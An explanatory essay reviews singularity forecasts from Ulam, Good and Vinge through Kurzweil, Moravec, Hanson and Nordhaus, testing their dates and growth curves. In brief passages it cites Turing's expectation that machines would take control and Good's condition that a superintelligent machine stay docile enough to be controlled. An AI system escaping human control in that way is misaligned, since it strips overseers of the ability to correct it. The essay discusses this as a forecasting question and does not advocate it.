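# Technological singularity predictions and what they imply for robots and human existence

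## What a technological singularity is, and who first predicted one

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine-driven change becomes too fast, or too deep, for past experience to guide forecasts. In the best-known version, people build a computer system that is better than they are at designing computer systems. That system designs a better one, which does the same, and before long machines make most of the discoveries and people can no longer foresee what comes next. Writers disagree about whether this will happen, when, and whether people would survive it. They also disagree about what the word means, so two people arguing over the date may have different events in mind.

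### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this setting is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that the trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

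Ulam paraphrased the remark from memory in a single sentence, and he did not specify whether he or von Neumann chose the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, suggests that he had technology in general in mind. In it, he attributed the coming crisis to a globe that had become too small and too poorly organised for the progress taking place on it. He had also begun to study automata that build other automata in the late 1940s, though Ulam's sentence does not connect this work to the singularity. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote von Neumann's view that there is a "critical size" of complexity. Below it, a machine can make only simpler machines. Above it, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex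 and more capable than itself.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The timeline dates the first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959 and credits it to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

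Good's later version became the classic one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage sometimes omit this condition. The quotation website organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence just before it.

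Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about its design looks more accurate so far, since he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the name "singularity". In an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The following year, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he presented the idea at a NASA symposium. The meeting's purpose, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) record, was to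 consider the science needed for exploring space over the next thousand years, but Vinge told the audience to expect the singularity much sooner.

Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had been saying "in thirty years" for thirty years, he also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes he added in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found that range reasonable.

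The forecast's thirty years ran out in March 2023, and by then no machine had clearly surpassed people in every area. If the claim was only that the *means* would exist, it is much harder to judge, because nobody can say what counts as having the means until somebody has used them. The wider range runs until the end of 2030.

Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw three possible routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than creating pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

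He also described what failure would look like, which forecasters do less often. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. In that case the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain (a factor of ten billion), and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s as chip design outgrew the designers. In 2003 Vinge added what he considered the strongest argument against his own position. People might get all the raw computing power they need and still be unable to organise it into a mind. He gave this a half-joking mathematical form, in which the best achievable effectiveness of software, *S*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

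*S* = *k* · log *H*

where *k* is a constant. Under this rule every doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount to the software. Even if hardware went on doubling on schedule, software would improve along a straight line, and there would be no runaway.

Vinge was sure, though, that the singularity will happen if it can. He argued that automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He considered human extinction a possible outcome. In the 2003 notes, he thought that planning might help in a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century, but would help very little in a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours.

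### Three claims under one name

Vinge wrote that von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds the essential feature of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the non-profit where he worked. Each school makes a modest claim that is fairly easy to accept and a strong claim that is not.

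The accelerating-change school holds that each advance in technology speeds up later ones, so more change is coming than the recent past suggests. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to date future inventions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for dated predictions, is its main advocate. A person can accept this view and reject those of the other schools. For example, an engineer who has watched computing get cheaper at a regular rate for forty years might expect that trend to continue for another forty. She may still think that machines will remain tools that people design, so there will be no intelligence explosion, and her method depends on the future being predictable.

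Yudkowsky named the second school "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that the future will become strange in a new way once something smarter takes over. The strong version of the claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's illustration was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, which weakens the claim. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had already argued with Vinge on an email list about whether people could understand their successors. Someone can accept unpredictability without accepting the other schools' claims. For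 example, a biologist might expect gene editing to produce a few people far cleverer than anyone alive, and have no idea what they will do. She rules out an intelligence explosion because each improved generation takes decades to grow up, and she sees no smooth curve leading to the breakthrough.

Good's argument is the core of the intelligence-explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can lead to further improvements in itself. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. A historian of technology could believe this and reject the other two schools. She might see the past as a series of stalls and lucky breaks that follows no curve, yet think that a machine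 able to redesign itself would improve rapidly. She might also think the result is predictable in outline, because a machine built to cure diseases would do so by whatever means it found.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support one another, while the strong ones conflict. A forecaster might, for example, describe the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any prediction about such a world contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, and assuming that the old rate of progress will still apply contradicts the strong explosion claim.

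Who first predicted a singularity therefore depends on which claim the term refers to. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had used it in print in 1958 to describe accelerating change. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge has the strongest claim to the idea that the outcome is unpredictable, although Good had already declined to guess what principles machines designed by machines would follow. These claims also require different evidence. A century of steadily cheaper computing supports accelerating change, but by itself it has no bearing on whether a machine can improve its own design.

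### What the mathematics means

In mathematics, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains, a singularity is a point where a graph runs off towards infinity and the equation stops giving meaningful results. A simple case is

*f*(*t*) = 1 / (*t*\* − *t*)

where *t* is the time in years and *t*\* is a fixed date. Suppose that *f* measures the world's research output in some unit, and set *t*\* at 2040, a date chosen only for the arithmetic. In 2030 the output is 1/10. It reaches 1/5 in 2035 and 2/5 in the middle of 2037. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the one after that a year and a quarter. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into the ten years before 2040. At 2040 itself the formula demands division by zero, and beyond that date it gives negative output, which is absurd.

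Exponential growth never becomes infinite, however long it continues. A quantity that doubles every five years only quadruples between 2030 and 2040. Only a steeper kind of curve, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, has a singularity in the strict sense, though people often call any steep curve "exponential".

Laboratories, energy and matter are finite, so modellers take a prediction of infinite research output as a sign that the equation leaves something out and must fail at some time before *t*\*. Physicists treat the infinity at the centre of a black hole in much the same way. If the model was any good to begin with, forecasters can use the date to estimate when to stop trusting it. Vinge's singularity doesn't require an infinity, only that "our models must be discarded".

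### Terms, and the chain from software to human life

Testing the prediction requires defining four terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a forecaster who requires AGI to match top professionals will give a later date than one who requires it to match only average workers. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks like a person but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which thinks better. He doubted that speed could replace quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would ever add up to one human insight.

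Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the mechanism that drives the intelligence explosion, which in turn leads to the supposed end state, the singularity. Their own definition of recursive self-improvement is stricter and requires a system to improve its *capacity to improve*, so a program that gets better at chess by practice would not qualify.

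A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with at least some control over its own movements. An AI program on a server can write a plan for a house, but a robot or a person has to lay the bricks.

In these terms, the forecast that matters to most people has three steps: better software speeds up research, faster research produces capable robots, and those robots, together with the software, change how people live and work, and perhaps whether they survive. Any step can fail while the others hold. Software may improve without speeding up research very much if experiments or chips are the bottleneck. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or automates chip production. A loop too weak to run away by itself might do so in combination with another. Research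 done on computers may advance quickly while robots are still limited by motors, batteries and too little practice in the physical world. Robots may also become capable but stay too expensive, or laws and customers may keep them out.

A prediction that depends on a long chain of steps is less likely than it seems. If each of the four steps (better software, faster research, capable robots, changed human life) has a 70 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has only a 24 percent chance. But human life can also change by a shorter path, which that figure doesn't cover. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, and his examples were programs for algebra and for engineering design, not robots.

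## Forecasts drawn from growth curves and computing power

Some forecasters date the singularity by fitting a curve to a quantity with a long record and finding the year in which the curve reaches a critical level. Since 1960, people have done this with world population, economic output and the price of computing. Such forecasts can fail because the curve stops fitting, as the population curve did, or because reaching the critical level means less than the forecaster thought. Hans Moravec, for example, was roughly right about cheap computers but wrong about the robots he expected to come with them.

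### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published a short paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. In most species crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. The authors suggested that humans differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping its members alive and grows faster per head. They fitted this formula:

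*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. The typical gap between the formula and the historical estimates was only 7 percent. The authors calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110.

2026.87 falls in mid-November, which explains the choice of Friday the 13th. But the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day can only have been a joke. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), some commentators took the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek.

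| Year | Formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The real population was ahead of the formula for three decades, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Accounts differ on when it fell behind. IBTimes UK puts the change around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead in 1994. Present-day population estimates put the change in about 1994, so both are nearly right. The gap then grew quickly, and for 1 January 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people, when there were a little over 8 billion.

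The fit failed because birth rates fell. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. As survival improved, families chose to have fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, so growth stopped accelerating almost as soon as the paper was published.

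The formula would have failed even without contraception. It implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 14 percent a year in 2020. Even the most fertile societies on record have had only about 50 births a year per thousand people, so their populations would have grown by roughly 5 percent a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate passes 5 percent in 2007, so actual growth had to fall behind it by then, as anyone could have calculated in 1960.

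The paper also discussed how population growth might stop. A constant population, it said, required about half the birth rate at the time, or slightly more than two children per family, and society would need a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to achieve this. In most countries, parents later reduced births to about that level without such a mechanism.

The date was also less certain than the margin of five and a half years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. A hyperbola's end date is very sensitive to the last few data points, which come from a period when the process may already be changing.

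### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's paper had only a loose account of why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a better one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that everybody can use a new idea once somebody has had it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions a year. He then assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Together these assumptions give

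d*P*/d*t* = *c* · *P*²

where *P* is population and *c* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *P* shows that the growth *rate* is proportional to the size of the population. The solution is again a hyperbola.

Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years, and found that growth rates had risen roughly in step with population until the twentieth century. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the inhabited world into five parts: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people means more ideas, the larger parts should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. Eurasia with Africa was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five cases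 are not many, and these places also differed in climate, crops and the animals they could domesticate.

In the full version of Kremer's model, people above a certain income have fewer children, which breaks the loop, so the model does not predict an infinite population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that von Foerster's date has passed with the population still finite, and that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. In this version, AI systems replace the extra people. A company can copy a program without waiting for anyone to raise a child, so the part of the loop that broke in the 1960s might hold.

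### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled estimates of world output over two million years as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with fast transitions between them. The world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

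The move to farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and the move to industry by a factor of about 140. If another transition of similar size follows, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson also noticed that world output had grown a few hundredfold under each earlier mode of growth before the next one began. He concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

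Hanson had only two transitions to generalise from, so the evidence for his forecast is weak. The result also depends on the doubling time for industry. Doubling in 6.3 years means growing by almost 12 percent a year, about three times as fast as the world economy grows by ordinary measures, and Hanson later used 15 years instead. With that figure, the next doubling time is between three weeks and three months. The older data are even less reliable, because nobody counted the world's output or population in 5000 BC. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that these estimates are too unreliable to support claims about smooth acceleration over thousands of years. The same problem affects Kremer's long series.

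Hanson's argument has an advantage over von Foerster's because it doesn't need infinite growth or a precise date. It gives a reason not to dismiss very fast growth as absurd. A farmer in 1500 who judged by the record of the previous five thousand years would have considered today's growth rates impossible. The pattern doesn't identify what would cause the next jump, though Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely candidate.

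### Moravec's brain estimate and his robots

To predict when computers would be as powerful as a brain, Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He began with the retina because its function is fairly well understood and robot-vision programs perform a similar one. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's neural tissue, he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

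Moravec's estimate treats the rest of the brain as if it were built like the retina, and nobody knows how good that approximation is. Other estimates are much higher. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Kurzweil has used 10¹⁶ for ordinary purposes and 10¹⁹ as a cautious upper figure. That upper figure is 100,000 times Moravec's, a gap of about 17 doublings, which would take 25 to 33 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. People who extrapolate computing power can therefore be very wrong about the brain and still give dates within a few decades of each other.

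Moravec expected cheap machines to reach his figure in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that does roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at standard precision, so his hardware forecast was close. He also gave a schedule for general-purpose robots in his book *Robot* (1999):

| Generation | Expected | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | Moves, sees and handles objects well enough to run programs for many different chores |
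| Second | 2020 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | Rehearses a task in a simulation of the world before doing it |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | Reasons and generalises |

Moravec's first generation of robots, due in 2010, is at least fifteen years late. The successful household robot of 2010 was the vacuum cleaner, which does one chore. In 2020 Boston Dynamics put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale for $74,500, and companies bought it mostly to inspect industrial sites. Laboratories had robots that learned by trial and error, but nobody could buy one that learned new housework this way. The company 1X didn't open orders for a humanoid robot meant for general chores until 2025, and it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through jobs it hadn't mastered.

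Lack of computing power can't explain the delay. Moravec thought his third generation of robots, the monkey-like ones, would need about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second. Nordhaus put an ordinary desktop computer of 2015 at about 10¹³. The two units are not quite the same, but desktop computers were clearly fast enough by Moravec's estimate, fifteen years ahead of his schedule.

Moravec also got the order wrong by putting reasoning last. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its internal models in October 2026, and soon afterwards withdrew three because of a sign error. However mathematicians judge the rest, developers are already attempting fourth-generation work with software while engineers still struggle with the first generation's. Moravec's order is odd because he had himself pointed out in the 1980s that reasoning is easier for machines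 than perception and movement.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), extending the accelerating-change view from technology to biological evolution. Kurzweil argues that the price of a calculation falls exponentially, and that the rate at which it falls also rises. He considers Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, only the latest part of a curve that began before the transistor existed.

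Kurzweil's two famous dates come from different steps. The 2029 date depends on both brain-level hardware and matching software. According to Fourmilab, a website that summarises his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a brain by around 2020. Researchers would also copy the brain's methods into software, so that by around 2030 a machine could pass for human in conversation.

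Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity mostly on arithmetic about hardware. He estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so a single year's new computers would have a billion times the processing capacity of all human brains.

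To reach that price by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every seven months, starting from the graphics card of 2022. If it doubles every eighteen months to two years, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second sometime between 2083 and 2104. Counting the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI programs use would bring those dates forward by several years. The earlier milestone has already been missed. At standard precision, the 2022 card has less than a hundredth of the computing power he estimated for a brain, two years after he expected $1,000 to buy that much.

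Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still predicts AGI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to Sarosiek's (2025) review, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*. By AGI, Kurzweil means a system that matches or surpasses people in every intellectual domain, which is more demanding than many definitions. It is less clear what would have to happen by 2045 for the second forecast to be correct. Sarosiek describes the Singularity as AI surpassing human abilities in all domains, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with our machines.

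### How his earlier predictions turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and reported a success rate of 86 percent.

Other assessments have been less favorable. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the list of predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

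Part of the gap comes from how the predictions were scored. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a year or two late, and many of his predictions are open to argument, for example over whether a technology is "common". A few are easy to judge. He expected people to write most of their text by dictation in 2009, and they did not. He expected life expectancy to pass 100 years by 2019, when in the United States it was about 79. His 2024 book again sets a date for defeating ageing. In one heading, he promises that diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, meaning that medicine will add at least a year of remaining life for every year that passes. Sarosiek complains that the book doesn't satisfactorily explain the earlier misses.

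Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate about computers and least accurate about how quickly bodies, habits and economies would change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* examines his economic claims from 2005, including that growth would make America's large debt look small by 2040. More than halfway through that period, the federal debt has grown considerably faster than the economy.

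Kurzweil's mixed record on dictation and lifespans doesn't settle his forecast for 2029, which seemed much more eccentric in 2005 than it does now. Sarosiek doubts the forecast partly because language models lack common sense, but the studies she cites tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Even if the date turns out to be roughly right, that wouldn't show that Kurzweil's method was sound, because he expected human-level AI to come from copying the brain, and the systems that have made his date look plausible learned mainly from huge amounts of text.

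### Choosing the points, and telling an S-curve from an exponential

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next one, and the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The obvious objection is that this pattern depends on which events are chosen. We remember recent history in more detail, so any list of milestones will tend to bunch up near the present, and a historian in 1500 could have produced a similar chart leading up to 1500. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen separate lists, several from scientists and reference works not concerned with the singularity. This shows that he didn't pick the events to suit himself, but the bias remains because all fifteen lists were compiled in the same century.

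In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil sees exponential curves like Moore's law everywhere, including in transistors, brain imaging, economic output and the number of mobile phones. Phone ownership shows why extrapolating such curves is risky. It grew exponentially for years and then slowed, because there are only so many people to own phones.

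Growth of this kind follows an S-curve, which looks like an exponential at first and flattens as it nears a limit. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and start out doubling every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the unlimited one has reached 32 and the limited one 31, a difference too small to detect in real data. After ten years they have reached 1,024 and 506. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil had used, argued in 2006 that the acceleration in Kurzweil's chart was the early part of an S-curve and would soon slow down.

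Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, so the overall trend continues. *Singularity draft review* (2005) is a blog review of his 2005 book by the economist John Quiggin. In the comments, Tyler Emerson defends Kurzweil and lists five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Emerson thought that a century of data put the burden of proof on the doubters. Another commenter replied that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop.

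Emerson also reported Kurzweil's reply that physical limits exist but are "not very limiting", based on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is a good answer to the objection that physics forbids the forecast, but a poor guide to what engineers can build at a profit by 2045. Kurzweil placed most confidence in carbon nanotubes to succeed the integrated circuit, and two decades later the industry still makes its processors from silicon. Quiggin, on the other hand, had written that transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years if the trend continued, but chipmakers have gone on improving their products by other means.

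### Hardware without software

Faster hardware does not fix bad software. Since 2022 the fastest supercomputers have exceeded Nordhaus's 10¹⁸ operations a second, but their speed alone has not made them intelligent. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in 2011 that software and brain science don't improve at the same pace as chips.

Kurzweil replied that software also improves exponentially. He cited a standard problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. He also argued that the human genome contains a limited amount of information, so the brain's basic design can't be endlessly complicated.

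The planning example shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a problem that people already know how to state. It is weaker evidence about problems like housework, where nobody can write down exactly what the program should do. The genome argument limits the size of the starting design but doesn't establish how hard that design is to find.

But the critics also underestimated hardware. Moravec argued in a 1998 paper that AI programs tend to improve as researchers get access to faster machines, and the progress of neural networks since about 2012 supports his argument. Some of the important ideas were decades old and became useful only when researchers could train large networks on large amounts of data. Computing power seems to be necessary for this kind of progress, and it also seems to make discoveries more likely. This supports a rough forecast for software, but not a prediction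 of a particular year.

### Would a singularity show up in the economy?

Quiggin's own objection was economic, asking how much of the economy computing will affect even if it keeps getting cheaper. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity is one. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 50% more, spending falls by a quarter.

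When the elasticity stays above one, a growing share of the economy grows as fast as computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990, once communications became digital. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most existing economic calculations irrelevant. When the elasticity is below one, computing becomes practically free and little else changes. Steady growth of about 3 percent continues only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one, and he was unconvinced that the singularity was near but unwilling to rule it out.

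Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, developed a similar idea in more detail. People need food as well as information, and factories need energy and materials, so he asked how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy or other inputs in production. If it can do so easily enough, growth accelerates, perhaps enormously; otherwise, better computers eventually stop affecting growth. He defined the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, and looked for signs of its approach in American data up to about 2014.

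Five of his seven tests were negative. Consumers were not shifting their spending towards industries with fast-growing productivity. Productivity growth had not accelerated. The price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 0.5 percent a year after 2000, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s. Capital was not growing faster than output, and wage growth had slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent. In the two positive tests, the share of income going to the owners of capital was rising, and so was the share of information in the capital stock, because of software and research, even though the share of computers had fallen. In his simulated economy, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of all income. If the trend since 2000 continued, this would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years.

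He called such projections a "primitive exercise". They extend a trend in a straight line, which assumes that change won't accelerate, but the hypothesis is that it will. The tests are better at showing what had not happened by 2014 than how far off it was. In the underlying simulation, which Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth speeds up gradually, with a constant rate of innovation, as capital takes a larger share of income. An intelligence explosion that began inside a few research laboratories might move much faster than this and show up late in national statistics.

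Nordhaus also considered whether official figures miss the benefits of digital products. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 percent of the economy. He wrote that if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by as much as 10 percent a year, overall productivity growth would be too low by only 0.025 percent a year. The correct product is 0.25 percent, which is noticeable but still too small to change his negative result on productivity to a positive one.

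Newer data are mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six indicators from the journal version, Nordhaus (2021). The lab warns that all six can be consistent with an AI takeoff without proving that one is coming. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, in The Nightly, reports an estimate that American productivity grew about 1.9 percent in 2025, just under the long-run average of 2 percent. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that AI was already contributing a lot, because output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment in them fell. His evidence comes from one group of industries, where either an ordinary computing boom or the start of something larger would appear first.

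In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter report that the five biggest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to roughly double that in 2026. They calculate that a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 to justify such spending. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, but companies have overbuilt before, as with railways and optical fibre.

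Quiggin republished his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) and wrote in a new introduction that it had anticipated nearly all of the current claims. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He was more careful when he reposted the review at the end of November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He wrote that superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or that AI might transform fields like coding and mathematics but leave most others unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

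## The argument that machines will design ever better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would build an even better one, so it doesn't need to assume a growth curve. The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

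### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
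2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, a much more cautious timeline than most advocates of the idea give. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. The term doesn't cover every obstacle, because that would make the conclusion trivial. If machines can't design better machines, for example, that makes one of the premises false and doesn't count as a defeater.

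Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI is achievable. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

He supported the step to AI+ by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning looks easier to extend, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

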